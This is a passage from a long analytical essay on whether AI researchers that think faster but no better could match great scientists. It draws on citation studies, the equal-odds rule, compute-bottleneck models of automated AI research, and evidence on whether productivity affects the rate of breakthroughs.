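The result most relevant to speed is an estimate of how many citations a scientist's best paper will get. With 100 papers, a scientist with a $Q$ of 1.2 can expect the best one to get about 30 citations, and a scientist with a $Q$ of 10 can expect about 250. Writing another 100 papers raises the expected citations of the best paper by about 7 for the first scientist and more than 50 for the second. Sinatra and colleagues concluded that low-$Q$ scientists are very unlikely to "get lucky", however much they publish.

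The median $Q$ in the fitted model is about 2.5, so the first scientist is near the bottom of the sample and the second is at the very top. Doubling output improves both scientists' best papers by the same proportion, a little over a fifth. The high-$Q$ scientist gains more in absolute terms only because their best paper was better to begin with.

None of this conflicts with the within-career version of the equal-odds rule. In the Q-model, the chance that scientist $i$ writes a paper with more than $H$ citations is

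$$\Pr(p > H/Q_i)$$

The chance that a paper passes a given citation threshold depends on the threshold and on the scientist, but not on how many papers the scientist writes or when. Each scientist therefore has a constant hit rate, as the rule requires, but the rate can differ enormously between scientists, and more so at higher thresholds. With the fitted values, a paper by a scientist with a $Q$ of 10 is about 50 times as likely as one by a scientist with a $Q$ of 1.2 to pass 30 citations, and several thousand times as likely to pass 250. If the scientist with the lower $Q$ worked 50 times as fast, they could expect to match the other's number of papers above 30 citations, but would still have far fewer above 250.

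### Could Q be something other than ability?

Sinatra and colleagues don't claim to know what $Q$ consists of. They point out that the mathematics would be the same if $Q$ reflected a scientist's education, institution, gender or field. They checked career length, decade, discipline and collaborators, and found no simple explanation. Removing individual co-authors from the data made little difference to anyone's $Q$.

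Simkin's 2021 paper showed how large differences in citations could arise without any differences in talent. In his model, authors copy references from other people's papers and are more likely to copy a reference to someone who already has many citations. He simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. In over half of the runs, at least one of them wrote three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. In the lottery model, the chance of one scientist getting three is about 0.2%.

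Authors do seem to copy references. Simkin earlier studied misprints that spread from one reference list to another, and the results suggested that authors copy about 80% of their references. A made-up reference in a publisher's template also collected 400 citations because authors forgot to delete it.

The simulation shows that early luck can turn into something that looks like a lasting personal quality. However, its scientists publish all their papers at the start, so it doesn't show what would happen over a career. If a high $Q$ came mainly from reputation, we would expect a scientist's later papers to do better than the earlier ones, but Sinatra and colleagues didn't find this. *Reputation and Impact in Academic Careers* (2013) provides some direct evidence on reputation's effect. In its statistical model, an author's reputation adds almost nothing to the rate at which highly cited papers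 gain more citations, though it could still help a new paper get noticed.

Simkin also argues that citations miss some of the greatest mathematicians. Only 6 of 22 Abel Prize winners appear on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, isn't among them. But pure mathematicians get few citations compared with scientists in larger fields. Those 6 winners, 27% of the total, are among the most-cited 0.93% of mathematicians, which Simkin acknowledges couldn't happen if citations were completely random.

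Where a scientist works also matters. *Where Discovery Happens* (Chandra and Xu, 2025) compared life scientists' output before and after they moved to a new institution. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2025), it attributed 50–60% of a scientist's research output to the institution, and two-thirds of that effect to the presence of star researchers. The exact numbers are uncertain, since an earlier draft, *Productivity Differences in Fundamental Life-Sciences Discovery* (Chandra and Xu, 2024), attributed 40–50% of the differences *between institutions* to the institutions themselves, and only 20–25% of that effect to stars.

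If part of a great scientist's success comes from good surroundings, a middling AI researcher in the same surroundings could achieve some of that success without thinking any better. But if the surroundings help mainly because they include other great scientists, a group made up entirely of fast, middling researchers would lose that benefit.

The sample is another limitation. The 2,887 physicists are little more than 1% of those in the database, and all lasted at least 20 years in a profession that many people leave. Sinatra and colleagues got similar results with looser criteria, but their data still lack young scientists who left after a few papers. They also found that scientists whose early papers did well were slightly more likely to stay. Those who left therefore probably had lower $Q$ values on average, which would make the real range of ability wider than the study's.

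### The same pattern in films, music and software

Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the Q-model to 28 kinds of career in film, music, books and science. They measured impact by citations for papers, play counts for songs, and the number of ratings for books and films. The model fitted all four areas. Luck accounted for just over half of the variation in every kind of career, including theoretical computer science (0.517) and space science and astronomy (0.555). Differences between individuals therefore accounted for a much larger share than the one-fifth in the original physics sample. The two studies used different data, and it isn't clear which estimate would be closer for AI research.

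Their examples support both sides of the argument. The film director Christopher Nolan has a $Q$ of about 1,719 because many of his films attracted huge audiences. Michael Curtiz has a $Q$ of only 4.8, but he directed *Casablanca*. One lucky attempt can therefore produce a classic, as supporters of more attempts hope, although it didn't make Curtiz's other films popular.

Janosov and colleagues also found that popularity has little to do with how highly people rate a work. The number of ratings had a correlation of 0.022 with the average rating for books and 0.151 with the critics' score for films. In his 2020 paper, Simkin concluded that $Q$ is more likely to measure skill at marketing than skill at making good work. This evidence is too weak to support that conclusion for science, because readers choose which books to read and rate, so an obscure book with a few devoted fans can score as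 well as a masterpiece, and there is no equivalent test for physics papers. But if $Q$ partly measures skill at attracting attention, the gap in $Q$ exaggerates the gap that matters to an AI company, which needs its training methods to work whether or not anyone cites them.

Software gives a measure of impact that is closer to usefulness. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied developers who publish packages, pieces of code that other programs can build on. They measured each developer's impact by how many other packages came to depend on their work. Their main analysis covered about 14,000 careers and followed a plan registered in advance.

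Some developers reliably had more impact than others, but in the main analysis these lasting differences explained only about a fifth of the tendency for one successful project to predict the next. The rest looked like momentum, where one success makes the next more likely but the effect fades. This split is uncertain, because the share explained by lasting differences rose to between 35% and 100% when Ibrahim and Zaki removed a period with missing data. They also decline to call the lasting differences ability, partly because developers on the platform judge code differently depending on who wrote it.

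Ibrahim and Zaki then looked at whether the spread of AI coding tools had changed the pattern. Earlier experiments had found that such tools speed up individual programming tasks, in one case by 56%. If speed could easily replace ability, we might expect lasting differences between developers to matter less after the tools arrived. In a comparison of 421 developers before and after January 2023, these differences mattered about as much as would be expected from longer careers alone. This is weak evidence, because the researchers couldn't tell who was using AI and the margin of error was wide enough to hide a substantial change.

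### Problems that stay out of reach

In the Q-model, great results take a weaker researcher many attempts but are never impossible. The luck factor has no upper limit, so even someone with a $Q$ of 1.2 would eventually write a paper with 250 citations. A stronger claim is that a weaker mind could work on some problems forever and never solve them.

The LessWrong forum discussion *cot scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* began with the idea that more thinking can replace a better model, so that GPT-4 with 100 times the computing power for thinking would show what GPT-5 could do. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) A commenter objected that no amount of thinking would enable GPT-2, a much older model, to solve the problems in the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. Someone replied that nobody had trained GPT-2 to reason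 step by step, and that a model of the same size might do far better with such training. That may be true, but the training would improve the quality of the model's thinking, so the gain wouldn't come from speed alone.

The main argument came from a commenter who compared two people, a capable one who solves a problem in a month and a less capable one who fails to solve it in 20 years. The commenter thought the second person would be unlikely to succeed in 40 years. Someone replied that the benefits of thinking time grow logarithmically, so a fairer test than doubling the time is whether someone who fails after 100 months could succeed within 10,000 months, or about 830 years. The first commenter expected progress to level off before then but conceded that nobody can observe this.

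Machines could make the question practical. The same commenter estimated that a large language model produces text about 300 times faster than a person reasons, allowing for an eight-hour working day. At that speed, 10,000 months of thought would take less than three years.

In other replies, people questioned how much we can learn from human experience. One said that the greatest thinkers tend to be both highly intelligent and unusually persistent, so it is hard to know which made the difference. Another said that nobody has ever thought about a problem for thousands of years, and that a whole career is less than 1,000 times as long as a good two-hour think. An 80,000-hour career is actually 40,000 times as long, so human experience covers a wider range than this person suggested, though very few people spend a career on one problem.

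A more hopeful reply is that people rarely solve hard problems by holding everything in their heads. They take notes, build tools, and use results others have established. A student who knows calculus can solve problems that defeated ancient mathematicians, without being any cleverer. A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested that AI systems could similarly divide a long project into short pieces, and guessed that most tasks would divide into pieces of about eight hours.

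The sceptical commenter on LessWrong agreed that science advances like a ratchet, but thought it does so only within the limits of what people can manage. On this view, a problem that breaks down into simpler ones wasn't so difficult. This makes the claim hard to test, because any problem that ordinary minds eventually solve would no longer count as difficult. A better version of the objection is that finding the right pieces may be the hard part. Calculus makes the student's problem routine because Newton and Leibniz had already invented it. A fast, middling researcher could try many ways of dividing up a problem, but would also have to recognise a good one.

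Speed should help a great deal where the needed knowledge already exists. Wang and Barabási report that scientists began active research at about 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at about 31 by the end. They partly attribute the delay to the growing amount that scientists must learn first. A machine that studies 50 times faster than a person would get through those eight extra years in about two months.

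## The case that experiments and sequence, not thinking, set the pace

A machine that reads 50 times faster than a person can soon learn what other people have found out, but it can't learn the results of experiments that nobody has run. If each attempt means growing cells for a month or training a model for a week, a researcher who thinks 50 times faster makes far fewer than 50 times as many attempts, contrary to what the arguments so far have mostly assumed. On this view, fast researchers would spend most of their time waiting, whether they were middling or great.

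### Thinkism

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticized the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he called "thinkism." He objected to forecasts that a superhuman AI would work out how proteins fold within hours and have its first nanotechnology within days. An essay he quoted made the case for speed alone, saying that even humans could probably solve such problems if they had hundreds of years to think.

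Kelly replied that nobody will discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain enough data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks. He wrote that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates, but someone still has to check it against the real thing. Kelly did expect AI to speed up science, and hoped it would do so significantly, but he didn't think the results would come overnight.

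A reply, *Think Twice* (2013), argued that people have often had the materials for an invention long before anyone put them together. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have built hot-air balloons, but the first historic flight was in 1783. The reply also listed four ways to get experimental results sooner: run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. Laboratory robots can already test 1,536 compounds at the same time.

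These are good points against Kelly, but they give little support to the case for speed alone, because running many experiments at once takes equipment and choosing them well takes judgement. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand, but that would be a result of better thinking, not faster thinking. The balloon example may even count against speed, since people failed to invent the balloon in well over a thousand years of ordinary thought, although few can have spent much of that time on the problem.

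In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones gives Kelly's argument a mathematical form. He treats research as a set of tasks that must all be done. To develop a cancer drug, for example, researchers have to find a harmful mutation, work out what the protein does, find a compound that blocks it, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. Suppose AI does half the tasks, and good work on one can't make up for a shortage of another. Even infinitely productive AI would then only double the progress that a given budget buys, because the other half of the work costs as much as before. In the model, making AI 1% better at its tasks speeds up progress by 1% times AI's share of research spending. That share falls as AI improves, so each further 1% improvement speeds up progress less.

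### What AI researchers expect

AI research should suit a fast thinker better than biology does, because its experiments run on computers, but it still depends heavily on those experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

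In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee. The copies would have the same skills as the employee and think 30 times faster, so the company would have 900 times as much thinking. They would run on separate chips, and the company's computing power for experiments would keep growing at the usual rate. This is close to the speed-only case because the quality of thinking stays fixed, but it also increases the number of thinkers.

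Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) summarises the five respondents' answers as progress becoming 2 to 20 times faster. Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. The table gives their guesses for overall progress, then how much three improvements would speed up the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
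|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times faster | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | About 3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than removing bugs | More than removing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 5% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

Only one person guessed 20. The researchers also disagreed about whether the speedup would last. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to come 10 times faster, but ten years' worth to come only about 3 times faster. Researcher 5 expected the reverse, with a speedup of 3 for three years' worth of progress and 5 to 10 for ten years' worth. Participants gave reasons for both patterns. One thought the easy improvements would run out without more computing power, and another thought a new paradigm would probably arrive and open up more exploratory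 work.

The five interviewees were a small and biased sample because they came from the interviewers' own network, and they spoke before AI agents could do much research. But the same concern appears in more recent interviews. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, although some participants saw it as an engineering problem that more scaling would solve.

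According to Forethought, small experiments would speed up most, because researchers spend more time writing the code for them than running them. If a small experiment takes 95 hours of thinking and coding and 5 hours of running, a researcher who thinks and codes 50 times faster finishes it in about 7 hours instead of 100. If a large experiment takes 20 hours of work and 80 hours of running, the same researcher still needs more than 80 hours. Careful debugging also helps large experiments less, because researchers usually find the bugs at smaller scales first.

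A fast researcher could therefore try to replace large experiments with many small ones, but this works only when the small results hold at larger scale. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2, so a researcher who tested it only on GPT-2 could have dropped a method that later proved very useful.

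Some work needs little computing power, such as writing better prompts, building tools around a model, or fine-tuning it for a particular job. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making an existing model run more efficiently. But some of these gains are limited. Code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. The research that speeds up first may therefore also run out of improvements first.

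### Thought and computing power as imperfect substitutes

Economists often use a "constant elasticity of substitution" function to describe two inputs that can partly replace each other. For AI research, it is

$$Y = \left(\alpha L^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $Y$ is the pace of progress, $L$ is the amount of thinking, $K$ is the computing power for experiments, and all three equal 1 today. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much thinking matters relative to computing power. The substitution parameter $\rho$ sets how well one can replace the other. At $\rho = 1$ they are perfect substitutes. At $\rho = 0$, where the function becomes $L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}$, more thinking keeps helping without limit, but by less and less. Below zero, a fixed amount of computing power puts a cap on progress.

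Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, works through an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He sets $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\rho$ to −0.2 and holds computing power at 1. As $L$ grows without limit, $L^{-0.2}$ shrinks to zero, which leaves

$$Y_{\max} = 0.5^{1/(-0.2)} = 2^5 = 32$$

Progress could then never be more than about 30 times faster than today, no matter how many AI researchers there were or how fast or clever they were. At $\rho = -0.4$ the cap is about 6 times, and at $\rho = -1$ it is 2 times.

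Progress approaches the cap slowly as thinking increases. With $\rho = -0.2$, 50 times as much thinking makes progress about 5 times faster, and 900 times as much, as in the interviews, makes it about 10 times faster. A millionfold increase makes it only 24 times faster. For a researcher who thinks 50 times faster, the exact value of $\rho$ doesn't matter much, since progress is 3.5 times faster at $\rho = -0.4$ and 7 times faster at $\rho = 0$. The dispute over the cap matters much more for forecasts in which the amount of thinking grows many thousandfold.

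### Conflicting estimates

Estimates of $\rho$ from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the cap between 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI used a figure of about −0.4 from American manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\rho$ for AI companies directly, using 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

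Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If the two were hard to substitute, we would expect companies to spend a growing share of their research budgets on staff, so that people didn't become the bottleneck. The companies instead bought so much more computing power that its share rose. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.6 and no cap at all. (The elasticity is $1/(1-\rho)$, so anything below 1 means a cap.)

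But frontier models also grew, so a realistic test of a new idea needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the margin of error includes zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

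The second estimate depends on a doubtful assumption. Whitfill and Wu had almost no figures for research computing power, so they set it at a third of training computing power for every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if that number did change. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

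### Reasons to doubt the cap

Davidson thinks the most likely value of $\rho$ is between −0.2 and 0, which would put the cap above 30 or remove it. He argues partly that the economic estimates come from situations very unlike automated research. They typically cover twofold changes in the ratio of workers to equipment, whereas AI could increase the amount of thinking by a factor of thousands. They also measure what happens when a firm gets more workers, not faster or cleverer ones. And estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have most of. A factory that doubles its staff will be crowded until someone redesigns the production line, but fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

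Davidson also points out that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Sceptics can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and those get larger as the models do. But he says that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed as it should have if such experiments were the bottleneck.

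In a related argument, a commenter pointed out that the formula treats thinking and computing power alike, so a shortage of thinking should also cap progress. Yet extra chips have stayed useful, the commenter argued, even though computing power has grown far faster than the number of researchers. Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to using raw computing power in the formula. He thought it less effective against the version that uses near-frontier experiments, because the number of such experiments hasn't grown in the same way.

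These are good reasons not to borrow a number from manufacturing, but they don't show what the right number is. Davidson's view that a cap below 10 is implausible rests on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited thinking. Several of the gains he lists, such as much better ideas and better-designed experiments, depend on the quality of thinking as well as its speed. He also cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was 6 times. That is slightly more than the formula gives for a 50-fold increase in thinking at $\rho = -0.2$, though both numbers are very rough.

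### How many researchers can work at once

More computing power would not remove every delay. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only so many researchers can do useful work at any given time. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Standard growth models leave out this limit. In them, doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion however much effort there already is.

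In Trammell's model, useful research effort equals the total effort or the amount that current tools can divide up and coordinate, whichever is smaller. He calls these tools "parallelization technology", and gives Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents as an example. The effect of automating research then depends on how quickly the tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the limit makes no difference and the standard forecast holds.
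- If they improve more slowly than effort grows, but faster than the technology that the research is advancing, progress still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody knows which case applies to AI research, and Trammell says the question has barely been studied. He doesn't claim that the limit will prevent an intelligence explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks need not prevent one if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

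### Why speed escapes part of the limit

One of the two sources of the limit that Trammell identifies is coordination, since a million researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating work and learn from each other's results. A single fast researcher largely avoids this problem, because it remembers what it has tried and can build each step on the last. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some problems are inherently sequential, so more parallel computing doesn't help. Suppose a theory needs ten ideas, each of which takes a month of thought and depends on the one before. Fifty copies working at human speed might still need close to ten months, but one researcher thinking 50 times faster would need about six days.

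*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) doesn't distinguish between adding more agents and making them faster. It assumes that 10% of scientific work is a chain of new insights, and that AI can speed up only the other 90%. Science could then go at most about ten times faster, because adding agents can't shorten the time the chain takes. That may be true, but faster agents would get through the chain sooner, at least where an insight comes from thinking and not from seeing a new result.

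The second source of the limit is the experiments themselves, where faster thinking helps much less. A training run is a long series of computations, many of which have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each run shorter. If a project needs ten week-long training runs in a row, with a week of thought before each, a human takes 20 weeks and a researcher who thinks 50 times faster takes just over ten.

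### Correlated copies

Extra copies have another weakness, which is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. A simple statistical model shows how large the loss could be. If $n$ researchers each judge how promising an idea is, and their errors have a correlation of $r$, then averaging their judgements is as accurate as averaging those of

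$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent researchers. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred copies are worth about two independent minds, and no number of further copies would get beyond two. They could still write a hundred times as much code.

Giving copies different jobs can help. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested teams of AI agents on several tasks, including speeding up small programs that run on AI chips. Agents with specialised roles and shared experience produced programs that took 2–28% less time to run than those from agents working independently. They also did better than agents that shared experience but had no specialised roles. Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to train AI teams to be more varied than human ones, though he considers the lack of variety a severe limitation today.

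A single fast researcher has blind spots too. It can correct some by reflection, but it often needs an experiment to correct a mistaken belief about what works.

### Choosing experiments

If experiments are scarce, choosing them well matters more than thinking fast. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 substantial experiments a year, and a middling researcher chooses experiments that lead to an improvement one time in 50. If the chips are already busy, the company gets two improvements a year whether that researcher thinks at human speed or 50 times faster. With a researcher whose choices succeed one time in ten, it gets ten improvements a year.

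Speed could still help if a middling researcher with 50 times as long to think chose better experiments. The people Forethought interviewed disagreed about whether this would happen. One expected that near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", partly because noisy results limit how well anyone can choose. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that the fast copies might pick more of those. Two participants in the 2026 interviews said that AI can easily produce many ideas and that the hard part is telling good ones from bad. Researchers have recently begun to measure this skill in AI systems.

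It is also unclear how much speed can help a researcher acquire that skill. A commenter on Davidson's post argued that research taste comes from contact with experiments at the frontier and goes out of date as the frontier moves. Davidson replied that AI researchers can learn from all their copies' work. If an advance takes 1,000 experiments, a human might see ten, while an AI could study all 1,000. Thinking faster would help the AI study them, but the experiments would still take just as long to run.

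## Does the share of breakthroughs hold steady when output rises?

A fast researcher may be able to make many more attempts if the work needs few experiments or the company has spare chips. But if output rises tenfold and the hit rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the researcher gets no more hits than before. Simonton's evidence that the hit rate stays constant came mostly from small groups of famous people. Later researchers have tested this on much larger samples, and some have compared the same scientists at different times.

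### Whether everyone shares one hit rate

Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues (2020), in *Strict Equal Odds*, tested the strict form of the equal-odds rule, in which everyone has the same hit rate, by looking at how much people's hit counts vary. If 1,000 scientists each wrote 100 papers, and every paper had a 5% chance of being a hit, they would average five hits each, and luck alone would leave about 97% of them with between one and nine. A much wider spread among real scientists would mean that their hit rates differ, while a narrower spread than luck would produce would mean that something is wrong with the equal-odds rule itself. The test needs only summary figures, so they could apply it to published studies of brainstorming, scientific productivity and "divergent thinking" (coming up with many answers to an open question).

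*Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* (2022) reanalyses a small dataset on 50 eminent American neurosurgeons active between 1965 and 1979. Their citations rose roughly in proportion to the number of first-author papers they wrote, with a correlation of 0.61. A straight line through zero, which the equal-odds rule predicts, fit the data better than a more flexible line. But a model that gave all 50 the same rate of citations per paper fit far worse than one that let the rate vary, and six surgeons had clearly higher rates than almost everyone else. So prolific neurosurgeons averaged about as many citations per paper as the others, although individual rates varied widely. A single very famous paper could put a surgeon in the top six, so these differences may not all reflect lasting ability.

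Kaur, Ferrara and colleagues (2014), in *Quality versus quantity in scientific impact*, compared the h-indexes of 996,288 authors with those of artificial "clones". They gave each author 1,000 clones with the same number of papers in the same years and fields, but assigned every paper the citations of a randomly chosen paper from that year and field. If the number of papers explained everything, about 2% of authors would score more than two standard deviations above their clones' average, and about 2% would score that far below it. The actual figures were 23% and 11%. Most Nobel laureates scored far above their clones, including some who had published little.

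The strict form of the rule is therefore wrong, but the case for speed doesn't depend on it.

### Prolific scientists have more hits per paper

Larivière and Costas (2016), in *How Many Is Too Many?*, compared this question to asking whether an archer who shoots more arrows also lands a larger share of them in the centre of the target. They used the publication records of about 28 million researchers whose first papers came out between 1980 and 2013. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 1% most cited in its field and year, excluding self-citations.

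Among researchers who started publishing between 1981 and 1985, the share of hits rose with output in every broad field. In medicine and the life sciences, the share was generally below 1% for those with fewer than 10 papers and 2–3% for those with more than 200. In the natural sciences, it was between 1% and 2.5% for those with at least 150 papers. Researchers with ten or twenty times the output of others thus had a somewhat higher share of hits, whereas the equal-odds rule predicts no difference.

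The results were less encouraging for researchers who started between 2009 and 2013. In medicine and the life sciences, the share of hits stopped rising at about 15 papers, and people with more than 30 had lower shares. The share also fell at high output in the social sciences and humanities. But it kept rising in the natural sciences, where some groups with more than 40 papers had five to seven times the expected number of hits. Larivière and Costas suggest that young researchers without permanent jobs may feel unable to be selective. The citation counts also stop at the end of 2013, so these researchers' papers had less than five years to collect citations, and some had only months.

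In *Quantity and/or Quality?*, Sandström and van den Besselaar (2016) studied about 48,000 researchers in Sweden, using papers from 2008 to 2011 and citations up to 2014. They set a lower bar, which about 3.5% of papers passed. The table shows the average number of passing papers per researcher at different levels of output.

| Papers in four years | Life and medical science | Chemistry, physics and engineering | Computer science and mathematics |
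|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 3–4 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 5–8 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 9–16 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.14 (9 or more) |

In the life and medical sciences, a researcher with one paper had about a 2% chance of a hit, while those with 9–16 papers had a hit rate of roughly 4%. In the social sciences, more papers still brought more hits, but not proportionally more. In computer science and mathematics, hits stopped increasing once a researcher had more than about eight papers. This is the field closest to AI research, so the ceiling, if real, would weaken the case for speed. But Sandström and van den Besselaar warn that journal articles may not represent the field's output well, and AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences.

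Output also predicted success less well as the threshold for success rose. Its correlation with the number of papers in the top 37% was 0.88, but with the number in the top 1% only about 0.5. Luck must account for some of this, since most people have no top-1% papers. Sandström and van den Besselaar put more weight on co-authorship. A prolific professor's famous paper also counts as a success for a doctoral student who co-wrote it, published nothing else and left research.

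A third comparison, *Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities* (2018), also found that prolific researchers did better per paper. The most productive scientists ranked 7.5 to 20.6 percentage points higher than the rest on three measures of average paper quality. In mathematics and computer science, the advantage was 4.4 to 21.8 points.

### Why prolific people are poor evidence about faster ones

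An archer who shoots 200 arrows a day is probably a professional, and an amateur wouldn't become as accurate just by shooting as many. Prolific scientists may likewise be more talented than others, and they often have other advantages. A large laboratory gives them more papers and better equipment. Fame attracts collaborators, who bring in more papers, and readers, who cite them. Larivière and Costas point to this last process, in which early recognition leads to more output and still more recognition.

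Suppose 90 researchers write 10 papers each, of which 1% are breakthroughs, while 10 better-funded researchers write 100 papers each, of which 3% are breakthroughs. Between the two groups, the share of breakthroughs triples as output rises tenfold. But if we sped up someone in the first group until they wrote 100 papers, we should expect one breakthrough, not three.

The comparison can also hide a decline in each researcher's hit rate. Suppose that writing ten times as many papers halves anyone's hit rate, and that the prolific researchers would have had a rate of 6% if they had written only 10 papers. Their rate at 100 papers is then 3%, so the comparison looks the same as before. But a researcher in the first group who wrote 100 papers would average only half a hit. More prolific researchers can therefore have a higher hit rate than others even if each researcher's own rate stays constant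 or falls as their output rises.

Someone who belongs to several large collaborations can also gain dozens of well-cited papers without doing the thinking behind all of them. In the Swedish data, papers in chemistry, physics and engineering had a median of 4 co-authors but a mean of 15.2, because a few had very long author lists. The most productive 6.3% of the Swedish researchers had 53% of the top-1% papers, or 46.8% when credit was split among each paper's authors.

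### The same scientist in busy and quiet years

Comparing people with themselves removes most of the lasting differences in talent. Michalska-Smith and Allesina (2017), in *And, not or*, did this for more than 1,600 members of the US National Academy of Sciences, using nearly 200,000 papers published between 1980 and 2006. They took pairs of adjacent years from each career and checked whether the busier year also had the better-cited work. They called a pair concordant if it did and discordant if it didn't, and scored each scientist by

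$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\text{total pairs}}$$

A scientist whose busy years always produced better work would score 1, and one who always traded quality for quantity would score −1.

The best paper from a busy year usually had more citations than the best paper from a quieter one, and the worst paper had fewer. The average citation count per paper was equally likely to be higher in either year. We would expect this if each paper were a random draw from the scientist's personal range of citations, because more draws produce a higher maximum and a lower minimum. To check, Michalska-Smith and Allesina shuffled each scientist's citation counts among that scientist's own papers and repeated the analysis. The shuffled careers looked almost the same as the real ones.

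Busy years did slightly worse than random draws would predict. The difference was small, with the distributions of scores for the average or best paper never more than about 10 percentage points apart between the real and shuffled versions. But it appeared for most of the measures tested, which suggests that writing more papers slightly lowers their quality.

This is the best available evidence for a nearly constant hit rate within a career, but the changes in output are small. The scientists averaged around 120 papers each over 27 years, or between four and five a year. A busy year might have twice as many papers as a quiet one, whereas a researcher thinking 50 times faster might write 200 a year. Busy years may also differ from quiet ones in other ways. A scientist with a new grant and three extra students will publish more without thinking faster or less carefully, and the students may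 supply ideas. Like Simonton's samples, this one contains only very successful people.

Citation counts may also miss the kind of work that suffers when output rises. Some researchers instead use a disruption score, which is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the older papers it drew on, as if it had replaced them. According to *Productive scientists are associated with lower disruption in scientific publishing*, scientists who publish more have more citations per paper but a lower average disruption score. The score also falls in a scientist's own most productive years, so differences in talent between scientists can't fully explain the pattern.

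Measures of citation and disruption can move in opposite directions because they identify different papers. Li, Livan and Righi (2023) found in *Breaking down the relationship between academic impact and scientific disruption* that an author's most disruptive paper tends to be well cited, but their most cited paper doesn't tend to be disruptive. A researcher who wrote more papers could therefore have the same share of highly cited papers but a smaller share that changed the direction of a field.

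The same team (Li, Livan and Righi, 2025) later identified the year in which each of 27,641 computer scientists and 34,526 physicists with long careers published their most disruptive paper, in *Quantifying the dynamics of peak disruption in scientific careers*. Work from that year was more disruptive when it followed a long period of focus and low output. This suggests that thought per paper matters, but the researchers inferred effort from the time between publications. A scientist with a two-year gap may have been thinking hard about one problem, running a department, or waiting for an instrument. A difficult project that eventually succeeds also leaves less time for other papers, which would produce the same pattern even if slowing down on an ordinary project achieved nothing.

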